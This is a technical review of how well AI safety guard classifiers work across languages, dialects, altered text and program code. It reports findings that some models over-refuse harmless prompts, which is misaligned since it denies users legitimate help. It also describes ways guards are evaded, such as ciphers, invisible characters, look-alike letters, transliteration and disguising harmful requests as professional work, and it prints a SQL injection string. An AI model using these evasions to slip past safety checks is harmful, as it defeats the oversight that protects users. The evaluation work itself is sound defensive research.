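Natively written benchmarks include harms that the standard lists omit. IndoSafety, an Indonesian benchmark, has seven local categories, including regional separatism and supernatural beliefs, and Llama Guard's categories cover none of them. IndoSafety also includes everyday speech. Chat models that seemed safe on formal Indonesian prompts gave unsafe answers much more often to prompts in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau.

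Building multilingual datasets takes a lot of work, and the results can cover languages and countries unevenly. AfriHate, a hate-speech dataset in 15 African languages, needed more than 20 institutions, and some of its languages still have fewer than 200 examples of hate speech. For AraSafe, 110 Arabic speakers from eight countries contributed 12,000 prompts, but about two-thirds of the contributors came from Egypt.

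Scores on native tests are hard to compare across languages because the items differ. In the HASOC hate-speech competitions, the best system scored 0.85 in Bodo, a language of north-east India, and 0.81 in English, even though Bodo had the fewest resources of the four languages. The Bodo score partly reflects its dataset, which had the easiest items and much higher agreement between annotators than the English dataset (0.633 compared to 0.366 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement).

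### What 37 benchmarks cover

Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks published between 2019 and 2026. Of these, 27 test safety, and the other ten test general language ability and serve as a comparison. The reviewers scored each one from 0 to 2 on nine dimensions:

| Dimension | What earns a 2 | Average of the 27 safety benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Native data | Text that mostly originates in the language | 1.07 |
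| Dialect and code-switching | Systematic coverage of both or either | 0.44 |
| Scarce data | A method for dealing with the shortage | 1.33 |
| Cultural adaptation | Local design from the outset | 0.96 |
| Local harm categories | Categories derived locally | 0.81 |
| Community validation | Participation by speakers throughout | 0.78 |
| Separate results | A full breakdown by language, with analysis | 1.44 |
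| Over-refusal | A measure of false alarms on harmless text | 0.93 |
| Operational use | Use in a live service | 0.78 |

Eight of the 37 benchmarks consist entirely of native writing, two of translations and two of synthetic text, while the other 25 mix methods. Only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten general benchmarks. Researchers evidently know how to collect data in these languages but have seldom done so for safety.

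Individual benchmarks have larger gaps than the averages show. Twelve of the 27 safety benchmarks score zero for local harm categories, and 18 score zero for dialect and code-switching. Seven don't address false alarms, and only five measure them systematically. LinguaSafe is one of the five. In Arabic and Thai, Claude gave fewer harmful answers than in English but was also more likely to treat harmless prompts as dangerous.

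Most of the benchmarks report at least some results by language, and some of the differences are extreme. On RabakBench, a Singaporean benchmark, WildGuard has an F1 of 78.9 in Singlish, the local English-based creole, and 2.3 in Tamil. AWS's Bedrock Guardrails score 66.5 in Singlish and 0.06 in Chinese.

The review's own scores are rough. Mustafa scored all 37 benchmarks, and Wu independently re-scored 12 of them. They gave the same score 51% of the time and were within one point 92% of the time, but the scale only runs from 0 to 2. Agreement was especially weak on native data and dialect. They then settled their disagreements and tightened the definitions, which should have helped, but a difference of a tenth of a point between two averages still means very little.

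### UbuntuGuard's policies and dialogues

*UbuntuGuard* combines local knowledge with machine translation. In a project led by Google, 155 experts in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda, including doctors, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders, wrote 8,091 queries on sensitive subjects. One Nigerian query concerns a belief among young smokers that their age protects them from the health risks of smoking. An English safety dataset would be unlikely to contain such a query.

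The benchmark's developers took a subset of the English queries and had GPT-5 write a policy for each, with five to eight rules for how an assistant should behave in that country and context. Two other language models then wrote conversations in which the assistant either follows the rules or breaks at least one. The developers used Google Translate to translate the policies and conversations into Akan, Ewe, Hausa, Igbo, Luganda, Nyanja, Swahili, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu. African experts chose the subjects but did not write the policies or the African-language text.

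The developers used an automatic quality score to filter out bad translations. They set the minimum score at 70% based on the judgments of native speakers of Swahili, Igbo, Yoruba and Hausa, who each checked 20 examples. The filter removed about three-quarters of the Igbo and Nyanja test examples and none of the Swahili ones. The remaining 2,307 examples may contain less of the local vocabulary that is hardest to translate.

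The developers tested eight guards and seven general-purpose models. The table gives F1 for all the guards and two of the general-purpose models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek 3.1.

| Model | English policy, English dialogue | English policy, African dialogue | African policy, African dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard (8B) | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
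| CultureGuard (8B) | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| DynaGuard (8B) | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (671B) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

The first five guards have fixed definitions of harm, whereas DynaGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard can apply whatever policy the operator supplies. Some of the low scores in the first column therefore have nothing to do with language. For example, an assistant can break a rule about referring smokers to a clinic without writing anything that Llama Guard's developers would call unsafe.

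The six models that score above 80 in English lose 11 to 17 points when only the dialogue is translated. Translating the policy as well lowers the score further for 11 of the 15 models. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard loses another 30 points, more than twice what it lost from the translated dialogue. A charity using that guard would probably do better to keep its policy in English, even if all its conversations are in Hausa. But DynaGuard gains almost 8 points from a translated policy.

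Poor translation may account for part of the loss. Before filtering, quality scores averaged 66% for the Hausa policies and 93% for the Hausa dialogues. For Igbo, the averages were 43% and 92%. Filtering removed the worst policies, but the rest may still be harder to follow than the dialogues.

If about half of the dialogues break a rule, as the design suggests, a guard that flagged every dialogue would have an F1 of 67. With African policies and dialogues, CultureGuard also scores 67, and PolyGuard scores lower.

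Error rates also differ between African languages. With English policies, *UbuntuGuard* reports average error rates of 19% in Swahili and 41% in Ewe for a selection of models. The Ewe translations have some of the highest quality scores in the benchmark, so the paper concludes that the models lack knowledge of Ewe. But the quality scorer is itself a GPT model that may have overlooked bad translations, and none of the four native-speaker checkers worked on Ewe.

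### ML-Bench and regional law

Benchmarks can also draw local standards from the law. In *ML-BENCH&GUARD*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built ML-Bench, later renamed BabelSafe, from 17 laws, draft laws and official guidelines. GPT-5 extracted rules from each document in its original language and grouped them into risk categories. Language models then generated test items from the rules in the same language, so no item was translated. The 14 languages are Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, English, French, Canadian French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish.

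The benchmark draws on 17 documents, but its rules for Dutch, German, Italian, Spanish and Hindi all come from the same law, the EU AI Act. The researchers used it for Hindi because India had no AI law. The benchmark therefore can't show what would count as harmful under Indian law or to Indian users.

ML-Bench contains about 56,000 items, 22,000 of them for testing. The simplest are "seed" queries, which pair a request that openly breaks a rule with a harmless one in nearly the same wording. "Refined" queries disguise harmful intent as professional or bureaucratic business, such as a compliance review. The responses are deliberately borderline. The table shows recall on each type.

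| Guard model | Seed queries | Refined queries | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 33% | 3% | 5% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 44% | 4% | 3% |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 68% | 21% | 24% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B), given the rule | 94% | 72% | 44% |
| ML-Guard (7B), given the rule | 99% | 97% | 44% |

Qwen3Guard has an F1 of 71 on the responses in PolyGuardPrompts and 6 on those in this benchmark, but language is unlikely to be the main cause of the drop. Zhao and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard and their own guard, ML-Guard, the relevant rule with each item, while the other guards, including Qwen3Guard, relied on their built-in definitions. They also trained ML-Guard on the benchmark's training portion. The result for gpt-oss-safeguard is more informative because it did not have that training. Given the rule, it caught 72% of the refined queries but missed more than half of the harmful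 responses.

Five language models labeled each item by judging it against the rule. Zhao and colleagues kept only items on which at least four agreed, so the test leaves out the items the models disagreed on most. Human raters checked 50 items per language and agreed with most of the labels. The main results combine all 14 languages, so a provider can't use them to find out whether a guard is worse in Hindi than in German.

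### Labels that may be wrong

The smaller *HaloGuard 1.0* model, with 0.8 billion parameters, misses an average of 9.5% of the prompts labelled harmful across seven English benchmarks. Its developers reviewed the failures and concluded that most of the apparent misses were harmless prompts with the wrong label.

Such corrections can change a score considerably. Suppose a guard misses 10 of 100 prompts labelled harmful, but 6 of those 10 are actually harmless. The guard has missed only 4 of 94 harmful prompts, so its miss rate falls from 10% to about 4%.

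The finding is plausible, since individual annotators often disagreed about PolyGuardPrompts too. But the developers were auditing tests of their own model and looked only at its failures. If the guard flagged a harmless prompt that was mislabelled "harmful", that mistake still counts as a correct detection. Relabelling only the misses can therefore raise a guard's recall but never lower it. A fairer audit would have independent raters relabel a random sample without seeing any guard's output, and would then rescore all the competing guards.

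All 17 languages in PolyGuardPrompts, a translated benchmark, share the English labels and therefore the same label errors. In an invented example, 10% of the items labelled harmful are actually harmless, and a guard correctly passes all of them. If it catches 95% of the truly harmful items in English and 75% in Hindi, its measured recall is 85.5% in English and 67.5% in Hindi. Both scores are too low, but the gap shrinks only from 20 points to 18. Inherited label errors are therefore unlikely to have caused the language gaps in the previous section. Translation errors could have caused those gaps, because such errors are more common in some languages than in others.

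### Public prompts and new prompts

A guard may also score well because its training data included the test or something very similar. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guards on 1,300 English prompts from public datasets and 145 that Young created for the study. The table shows the accuracy of five of the guards.

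| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 51.1% | 24.8% |

Part of the drop comes from the mix of prompts. About 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a guard that seldom flags anything gets far more easy points on the public set. Working back from Young's totals, Llama Guard 3 caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and 19% of the harmful new ones. Its 26-point drop in accuracy therefore almost disappears. Qwen3Guard's does not, since the same calculation gives about 91% and 30%. (These are estimates, and Young's breakdown of prompts by source adds up to 100 more than his stated total.)

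Young suggests that Qwen3Guard's training data may have included the public prompts (contamination), but acknowledges he can't prove it. Some of the public jailbreaks date from 2022 and 2023, so it would be unsurprising if the training data contained them. A direct test would compare these prompts with unpublished ones of the same style and difficulty. Young's new prompts differ in both, because many present a harmful request as research or corporate security work.

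Results on ML-Bench suggest that wording alone can cause a drop this large. Qwen3Guard's recall falls from 44% on the benchmark's seed queries to 4% on its refined ones. Both sets were written after Qwen3Guard's release, so it can't have memorised either, and the main difference is that the refined queries are disguised as professional requests.

Another possible explanation is that Young's labels follow a stricter policy than the guards do. He labelled 135 of the 145 new prompts as ones to refuse. In one of his published examples, a customer asks for a refund on an eight-month-old purchase, against the shop's policy. A shop assistant should probably say no, but few general safety policies would call the request harmful. In another, a user asks which household chemicals people should never mix, which is a request for ordinary safety advice. That prompt belongs to a group of ten borderline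 prompts on which Young reports a miss rate of 87.8%, and a guard that passed it was arguably right. Young reports very high annotator agreement (a kappa of 0.89), but that only shows the annotators applied his policy consistently.

Differences in policy and difficulty probably explain most of Qwen3Guard's drop, though contamination may also contribute. If policy is the main problem, a provider can write down its own rules and choose a guard that accepts them. But if the guard has memorised public tests, the provider needs unpublished prompts to measure how good it is.

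Contamination would also distort comparisons between languages. Any memorised test items are probably mostly in English and the other languages that dominate the training data. This would inflate scores in those languages more than in Hausa, so some of the measured gap would come from familiarity with the test. The charity could check for this by asking Hausa and English speakers to write prompts from the same brief and keeping both sets private.

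## Mixed languages, transliteration and altered characters

If the health charity asked Hausa speakers to write test prompts, many of the prompts would probably not be in pure Hausa. Some people would use English words for medicines, and others would leave out the hooked letters that most keyboards lack. Mustafa and Wu's review found that few safety benchmarks cover such text.

Mixed and altered text changes the input a classifier receives. Before a language model processes a message, a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which come from a fixed list of strings that were common in the developers' data. A common English word is usually one token, but *dukaan*, the Urdu word for "shop" in Latin letters, is more likely to become several, and the alternative spelling *dukan* may split differently. An invisible character inside an English word also breaks up its usual token, although a human reader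 sees no change. Language models can often recover the word from its fragments, but their safety training may have included few harmful examples in that form.

Some systems identify a message's language first so that they can choose a classifier, a threshold or a translator. But "Shop subah aath baje open hoti hai" doesn't belong to a single language, because it combines English words with Urdu grammar. Even without the English words, it could be either Urdu or Hindi written in Latin letters.

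### English words in mixed text

Kumar and colleagues tested PolyGuard and other classifiers on two datasets of code-switched prompts. The first is CSRT, whose developers used GPT-4 to merge translations of each harmful MultiJail prompt into one sentence that switches between many languages. The second is a version of Aegis in which Yang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to replace selected words in English prompts with words from one other language.

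The table compares F1 scores on these mixed prompts with scores on the English originals and full translations.

| Classifier | MultiJail, English | MultiJail, translated | MultiJail, many languages mixed | Aegis, English | Aegis, translated | Aegis, mixed with English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Judge | 91.2 | 38.5 | 50.0 | 83.0 | 42.5 | 74.1 |
| DuoGuard | 89.2 | 41.8 | 52.8 | 83.4 | 59.1 | 73.5 |
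| Llama Guard 2 | 77.5 | 62.4 | 65.9 | 60.8 | 51.7 | 59.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 79.8 | 67.4 | 62.2 | 66.9 |
| Google's moderation service | 83.1 | 80.9 | 82.2 | 74.5 | 73.6 | 72.9 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 94.1 | 86.4 | 88.6 | 87.9 | 83.0 | 85.1 |

(Kumar and colleagues appear to have swapped two of DuoGuard's MultiJail scores. The table uses the order that matches their other results for the same English prompts.)

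Llama Guard 2 scores almost 12 points lower on the many-language mix than in English, while Llama Guard 3 scores about the same on both. Llama Guard 3 may not always be this stable. When Yang and colleagues ran it on CSRT, its F1 fell from 80.2 in English to 75.3, slightly below its 76.7 on full translations.

The Aegis results are more consistent. Every classifier except Google's scores higher on mixed text than on fully translated text, and MD-Judge regains more than three-quarters of the points it lost when the text was fully translated.

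The English left in a mixed prompt probably explains much of this. In the Aegis version, the grammar and most of the words are still English, so a guard trained on English can use the context to infer what a foreign word means. In the sample conversions that Yang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, some of the replaced words were the ones that made the prompt harmful, so the guard can't always rely on English keywords.

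But a guard may also respond to individual English words regardless of what the sentence means. MD-Judge scored nearly perfectly when an English jailbreak text preceded a request in another language, which suggests that this sometimes happens. It would raise recall on harmful mixed-language prompts but could cause false alarms on harmless ones that contain the same words. A direct test would keep the number of English words fixed and vary whether the harmful words were in English.

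Neither dataset closely matches how bilingual people write. People don't normally switch between eight languages in one sentence, and everyday Urdu-English text often uses Urdu grammar with English nouns and verbs inserted. Such text contains less English for a guard to rely on, so the Aegis scores probably overstate how well guards detect harmful content in it.

### Urdu in two scripts

In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) examined Urdu in its usual script, Urdu in Latin letters and a mixture of Latin-script Urdu and English. They prompted five general-purpose models to act as classifiers, so their results don't directly measure guard models. Each model labelled about 4,500 social media posts as hate, offensive or normal, then translated each post into English and labelled the translation.

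Label instability is the share of posts whose label changed between the original and the English version. The "missed-in-Urdu" rate is the share that the model labeled hate or offensive in English but normal in the original.

| Model | Label instability | Missed in Urdu |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.9% | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.3% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 18.0% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 27.3% | 6.5% |
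| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 31.6% | 9.9% |

The percentages in the second column are low partly because they are calculated over all posts, including harmless ones. If half the posts were harmful, Qwen's 9.9% of all posts would be about a fifth of the harmful ones.

The English label isn't necessarily right either. GPT-4o gave 18.0% of posts different labels in English and Urdu, but it labelled only 2.4% of posts harmful in English and normal in Urdu. The rest either moved between "hate" and "offensive" or were labelled harmful in Urdu and normal in English. Translation may have removed the harm from some posts in that last group.

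The choice of translator also affects instability. On a sample of 125 posts, instability for the three largest models was 10% to 14% with their own translations, 12% to 15% with Google Translate and 19% to 25% with NLLB-200, an open translation model. The researchers attribute the higher figures to NLLB-200's weaker Urdu.

If a model wrongly passes both a hateful post and its English version, the post counts as stable and doesn't appear in either measure. All five models passed 1,216 instances that the original annotators had labelled as hate. Some of these labels may be wrong, and the researchers have not yet reviewed them.

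For every model, instability was lowest on the Latin-script and mixed posts. Kara-Isitt and colleagues suggest that Latin-script Urdu shares more words and tokens with English. They also warn that they used only one dataset per condition and converted the mixed dataset's emotion labels into harm labels. The Latin-script posts may have been easier to classify, so it is too early to conclude that Latin letters make Urdu safer to moderate. A stronger test would give the models the same posts in both scripts and compare their verdicts with reliable labels.

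### Altered Russian prompts

Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) compared the same Russian prompts in two scripts in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*. Their company, HiveTraceLab, built a guard with 0.6 billion parameters and tested it on 345 harmful and 450 harmless prompts that its team had assembled. On the original prompts, the guard missed 4.1% of the harmful ones and flagged 5.3% of the harmless ones. After transliteration into Latin letters, it missed 8.1% and flagged 13.1%, even though its training data included more than 3,500 transliterated examples.

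This is compatible with the Urdu result. Urdu speakers write in Latin letters every day, so language models have probably been trained on plenty of such text, whereas a program transliterated the Russian prompts. The Urdu study also measured consistency rather than accuracy.

Oblakov and colleagues applied seven other alterations, including changed capitalisation, added or replaced symbols, text typed in the wrong keyboard layout and informal rewriting. They then ran fifteen guards on the original and altered prompts. The table shows five of the guards.

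| Guard model | Missed, original | Missed, altered | False alarms, original | False alarms, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 8% | 15% | 3% | 5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard (0.6B) | 12% | 31% | 3% | 5% |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro (0.6B) | 5% | 13% | 2% | 13% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 43% | 38% | 2% | 8% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 38% | 16% | 7% | 24% |

Twelve of the fifteen guards missed more harmful prompts after the alterations. The three exceptions were all versions of Llama Guard, and they raised more false alarms. Llama Guard 4 may be treating unusual-looking text as suspicious regardless of its content. The false-alarm columns make the increase look larger than it is, because the original harmless prompts include thousands of easier ones that the team did not alter.

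F1 is misleading here because only about 8% of the original prompts are harmful, compared with 43% of the altered ones. Qwen3Guard's F1 rises from 80 to 89 after the alterations, although its miss rate nearly doubles.

Training on altered text helped HiveTraceGuard-Pro, but it also created a trade-off. Over six rounds of added data and one change to the training objective, detection of altered harmful prompts and false alarms on altered harmless ones repeatedly rose or fell together. The guard may have too few parameters to avoid this, but the team did not test a larger one.

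### Harmful content that a guard reads but does not block

A higher miss rate on altered text could come from capability failures, where the classifier can't read the text, or from policy failures, where it can read the text but doesn't flag it. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the two in Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard in their September 2026 audit, *Unread or Unenforced?*. They took 100 harmful English prompts and 100 harmless ones on the same topics, and altered each in 19 ways, ranging from look-alike letters and reordered words to ciphers. A short line before each altered prompt named the method used.

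As a guard processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The researchers trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to tell harmful plain prompts from harmless ones using these activations. They then applied the probe to the altered prompts without retraining it. If the probe can still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, the guard's activations contain information about the harm. The guard produces its verdict in the same pass through its layers, and a prompt counts as blocked if the guard gives "unsafe" a higher score than "safe".

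| | Guard blocks the prompt | Guard passes the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe detects harm** | Blocked because of its content | Read but not blocked: a policy failure |
| **Probe detects no harm** | Blocked without being read, perhaps because it looks odd | Not read: a capability failure |

This works only if the probe detects harm rather than something that happens to accompany it. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked the probe separately for each alteration and treated an alteration as unmeasured if the probe failed. The table shows how many of the 19 alterations remained after each check.

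| Check applied | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary significance test | 17 | 12 |
| Comparison among prompts of similar length | 6 | 7 |
| Comparison with undecodable text | 4 | 4 |
| Test on prompts the probe has not seen | 3 | 4 |
| Check on the guard's block rate | 3 | 3 |

The ordinary test checks whether the probe does better with the real "harmful" and "harmless" labels than with many random shuffles of them. But the harmful prompts average 86 characters and the harmless ones 74, so a probe can pass by detecting length. When the researchers shuffled labels only among prompts of similar length, most of the apparent successes disappeared.

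As a next check, the researchers asked the general-purpose models from which the two guards were built to write out the altered text in plain English. Llama Guard's base model never succeeded on 12 of the alterations, and WildGuard's never succeeded on 14, so the guards presumably can't decode those either. Any success the probe has on them must come from something other than the content, so the researchers used its scores there to set a minimum that it had to exceed on the other alterations. This left four alterations per guard and removed the most striking result of the first analysis, in which Llama Guard 3 seemed to decode 77 of 100 prompts in a simple cipher and pass them all.

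A probe might also recognise altered versions of prompts it was trained on. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues trained it on half the prompts, tested it on altered versions of the other half, and repeated this with 200 random splits. Its best score (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.985 to 0.845, and Llama Guard 3 lost another alteration.

The researchers excluded one alteration because WildGuard's verdicts on it gave little indication of whether it had recognised harm. WildGuard blocked 44 of 100 harmless plain-text prompts when the line naming the method came first, but only 25 of 100 harmful prompts altered with that method.

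Three alterations remained for each guard. When invisible characters were inserted into the text, Llama Guard 3 read but did not block 8.1 prompts per 100, and WildGuard 6.8. These figures were 17 and 23 when the probe had already seen the prompts. For look-alike letters, the number of prompts read but not blocked was indistinguishable from zero. Reversed word order is only a comparison, because it leaves the words intact.

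Even these small numbers may be too high, at least for WildGuard. The researchers count a prompt as read if its probe score is higher than those of 75% of the harmless prompts with the same alteration, so a quarter of harmless prompts also count as read. WildGuard passed 29 of the 100 harmful prompts. If the probe could not distinguish those 29 from harmless prompts, it would still count about 7 as read, which is almost exactly what the researchers found. The same calculation gives about 4 for Llama Guard 3, which passed 17, so its figure of 8.1 is better evidence of a policy failure. Zhang and colleagues treat both figures as lower bounds because a probe tends to under-count on prompts it hasn't seen, but false positives raise the count.

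The audit found little sign that the guards block text merely because it looks odd. On the surviving alterations, they blocked at most 1 prompt per 100 without "reading" it, under a lenient definition of "read" and using a probe that had already seen the prompts. Under the stricter definition and with unseen prompts, the figure was 7 to 26 per 100.

Neither guard blocked more than 2 of 100 harmful prompts in any cipher. The probe can't establish whether the guards had decoded any of these prompts, because the content could be present in a form that a simple probe can't detect. The low block rates therefore don't establish a capability failure.

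The method is also correlational, so it can show that information about the harm is present in a guard, but not that the guard could have used it to reach a verdict. The researchers next plan to run a more direct test, removing that information to see whether the verdict changes. The study covers only English and two guards, and guards can differ widely. On one kind of altered character, Llama Guard 3 blocked 85 of 100 harmful prompts and WildGuard blocked none. The results therefore can't establish why guards miss harmful content in Hausa or Urdu.

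### Converting text before classification

If a provider can undo the alteration before the guard receives the text, it doesn't need to know which failure occurred. To do this, it converts each message to a canonical form, the single written form in which the system judges all content. For altered characters, this conversion is called normalisation and can follow fixed rules, such as removing invisible characters or replacing look-alike letters with ordinary ones.

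In the audit, Llama Guard 3 blocked 98 of the 100 harmful prompts in plain text and 83 with invisible characters inserted, while WildGuard blocked 99 and 71. Removing the characters should recover most of the difference, whether or not the guards could decode the altered text.

Fixed rules can also be more reliable than training. An early version of HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed 67.5% of harmful prompts typed in the wrong keyboard layout, partly because the test handled a few letters differently from the training data. The released version was trained on matching data with a different balance of altered examples, and it missed 12.5%. A program with the correct keyboard table could reverse the substitution exactly, but it would first have to detect that the text was typed in the wrong layout.

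Normalisation can damage ordinary text in other languages. Persian and several Indian scripts use invisible characters to control how letters join, so removing them can change how a word is written. Some Cyrillic letters look identical to Latin ones, but replacing them with the Latin letters would garble Russian. Replacing Hausa's hooked letters with plain ones can make different words look the same. The rules therefore have to depend on the language or script, which is hard to determine in mixed text.

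As a precaution, a guard can judge both the original and the converted text and block the message if it classifies either as unsafe. This protects against a bad conversion but can increase false positives. If the guard's false-positive rate is 2% on each version, the combined rate could be as high as 4%.

Decoding ciphers makes this problem worse because the system may have to try many methods. If it checks the original message and ten possible decodings, each with the same 2% error rate and independent errors, about 20% of harmless messages would trigger at least one false alarm. The real figure would probably be lower, since most wrong decodings produce gibberish that a guard is unlikely to flag. Decoding can still be worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier defence, DecipherGuard, that recovered much of the lost detection by decoding prompts before classifying them.

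Decoding every input may also be impractical. According to AWS's *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, attackers can apply several encodings in succession or hide an encoded passage in normal prose. Checking for every possibility would slow the service and cause false alarms on product codes, technical documents and program code. The furniture retailer's stock numbers could easily trigger such alarms.

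AWS instead lets encoded prompts through and checks the model's response. This is sensible when the response is in plain language, because the check works however the user disguised the request. A second filter looks for prompts that ask the model to encode its answer, and customers who need stricter protection can block encoded text altogether. AWS gives no detection or false-alarm rates for any of these measures. The second filter also depends on the user asking for an encoded answer, and the user wouldn't need to ask if a customer had already tuned the model to reply in a cipher.

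Fixed rules are of little use for mixed languages or informal writing. Informal text has no stray characters to remove, and HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed 30.7% of harmful prompts after informal rewriting, its worst result for any alteration. Converting Latin-script Urdu back to its usual script requires guessing which word each spelling represents. X-Guard translates everything into English, which gives the classifier a familiar language but adds translation errors. In the Urdu study's sample of 125 posts, switching between Google Translate and NLLB-200 changed the final label on 14% to 23% of posts, depending on the model.

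## Harmful content in code

Translation and normalisation turn a message into prose that a guard model can judge. Program code is harder to convert because much of what a program does isn't expressed in words. A language model could first describe the program in English, but it would need to understand the code, and it's uncertain how well models can do that.

### Prose, purpose and flaws

Some code contains harmful language, such as a threat in a comment, an insult in a string literal (text that the program stores or displays), or a slur in a function name. The harm is the same as in a chat message, so a content classifier is the right tool. However, the classifier has to find the words among brackets and operators, and programmers run words together in names such as `listBannedCustomers`, which a tokeniser may not split between words.

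Malicious code is code intended to do harm, such as a program that records a victim's keystrokes. Its purpose matters more than its wording, since a program that encrypts every file in a folder could be a backup tool or ransomware, and the two may share most of their code. The user's request often makes the purpose clear, so an exchange classifier, which also takes the request as input, has a clear advantage over one given only the code.

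Insecure code contains a flaw that nobody asked for. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, describe a coding assistant that has to let people filter users by email domain. It copies this pattern from a popular web post:

`"SELECT * FROM users WHERE email LIKE '" + domain + "'"`

A program might build a database command by inserting whatever a visitor types. A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command and returns every user. The safe version sends the typed text separately from the command. Neither the request for the code nor the code itself contains anything offensive for a content classifier to flag. Static analysis tools, which check code for known faults without running it, are better suited to finding such flaws.

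| Problem | Where the evidence is | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prose in code | Comments, names and string literals | Content classifier |
| Malicious code | The request, and what the program does | Exchange classifier trained on cyberattacks |
| Insecure code | The structure of the program | Static analysis |

Biased code is hard to place in the table. When a loan-scoring function deducts points from applicants who belong to an ethnic group, the harm comes from the arithmetic. But the group's name will usually appear somewhere in the code, and a content classifier may react to it.

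### Better scores on cyberattacks than on code

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards on a benchmark of more than 100,000 items in eight domains, from finance to social media. (It is unrelated to PolyGuard, the 17-language project by Kumar and colleagues.) The benchmark's Cyber domain covers malware, phishing, attack techniques, known software vulnerabilities and misuse of code interpreters. For malware and attack techniques, a language model wrote malicious instructions that a user might send to a chatbot, so the harmful aim is usually stated in plain language.

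The Code domain combines biased and insecure code. For biased code, the researchers paired 12 applications with 17 groups that could face bias, and had a language model write both the prompts and the biased programs. For insecure code, a model wrote functions in C, C++, Python and Java with flaws from two standard lists of software weaknesses. For each function, it also wrote an instruction that would lead another model to produce it. The flaws had to be hard to spot, the code could not contain comments, and the instructions could not use words such as "secure", "weak" or "risky".

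| Guard model | Recall, Cyber | Recall, Code | F1, Cyber | F1, Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 86.2 | 36.0 | 88.0 | 51.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 69.8 | 7.5 | 81.6 | 13.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 53.3 | 52.0 | 51.8 | 50.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 75.9 | 29.0 | 83.5 | 39.0 |
| WildGuard | 86.2 | 50.3 | 80.2 | 55.0 |
| Aegis-Defensive | 80.8 | 56.1 | 85.6 | 63.5 |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 90.0 | 54.6 | 85.0 | 63.8 |
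| Granite Guardian (5B) | 89.5 | 50.9 | 87.7 | 64.0 |
| OpenAI's Omni moderation service | 46.9 | 0.1 | 59.1 | 0.3 |
| Azure Content Safety | 1.8 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Bedrock Guardrails | 79.7 | 37.4 | 80.2 | 44.3 |

All 19 guards score lower on Code than on Cyber. The best recall on Code is 56.1%, and the best F1 is 64.0. Kang and colleagues designed the benchmark to have equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. With that balance, a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 67, higher than any of the 19 guards has on Code.

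The labels probably explain some of the low recall. The instructions for insecure code describe ordinary functions in deliberately neutral words, and a guard that flagged them would also have to flag many innocent requests. A content guard probably should not block a request for a login form merely because the likely answer has a flaw. None of the four main harm categories in Microsoft's Azure Content Safety covers an unsafe database query, so its recall of 0.1% may be a poor measure of how well it analyzes code.

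The domain average also does not show which kind of code each guard catches. Biased code should be easier for a content classifier to detect because it names the groups it discriminates against, while the insecure code has no comments or warning words. A guard with 50% recall on Code could be catching nearly all of the biased programs and almost none of the insecure ones, so a provider concerned with only one kind needs separate recall figures.

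High scores on Cyber call for similar caution. Many items are requests that state a malicious aim, so a guard can do well by understanding English. A high score suggests that the guard is useful as a prompt classifier, but it is much weaker evidence that the guard would recognise malware from the program alone.

Newer guards aren't reliably better at detecting harmful content in code. Recall on Code fell from 36.0% for Llama Guard 2 to 7.5% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, then rose to 29.0% for Llama Guard 4. On items based on Instagram's rules, the series' average F1 rose from 29.4 for the first version to 60.5 for the fourth, but Meta's improvements on social media evidently did not carry over to code.

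### A score no better than guessing

The 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 has one of the higher recall figures on Code, at 52.0%, and an F1 of 50.0. Together these imply that about 48% of its flags were correct. On a balanced set, a guard that flagged half of the items at random would have slightly higher precision, at 50%, with a recall of 50% and the same F1.

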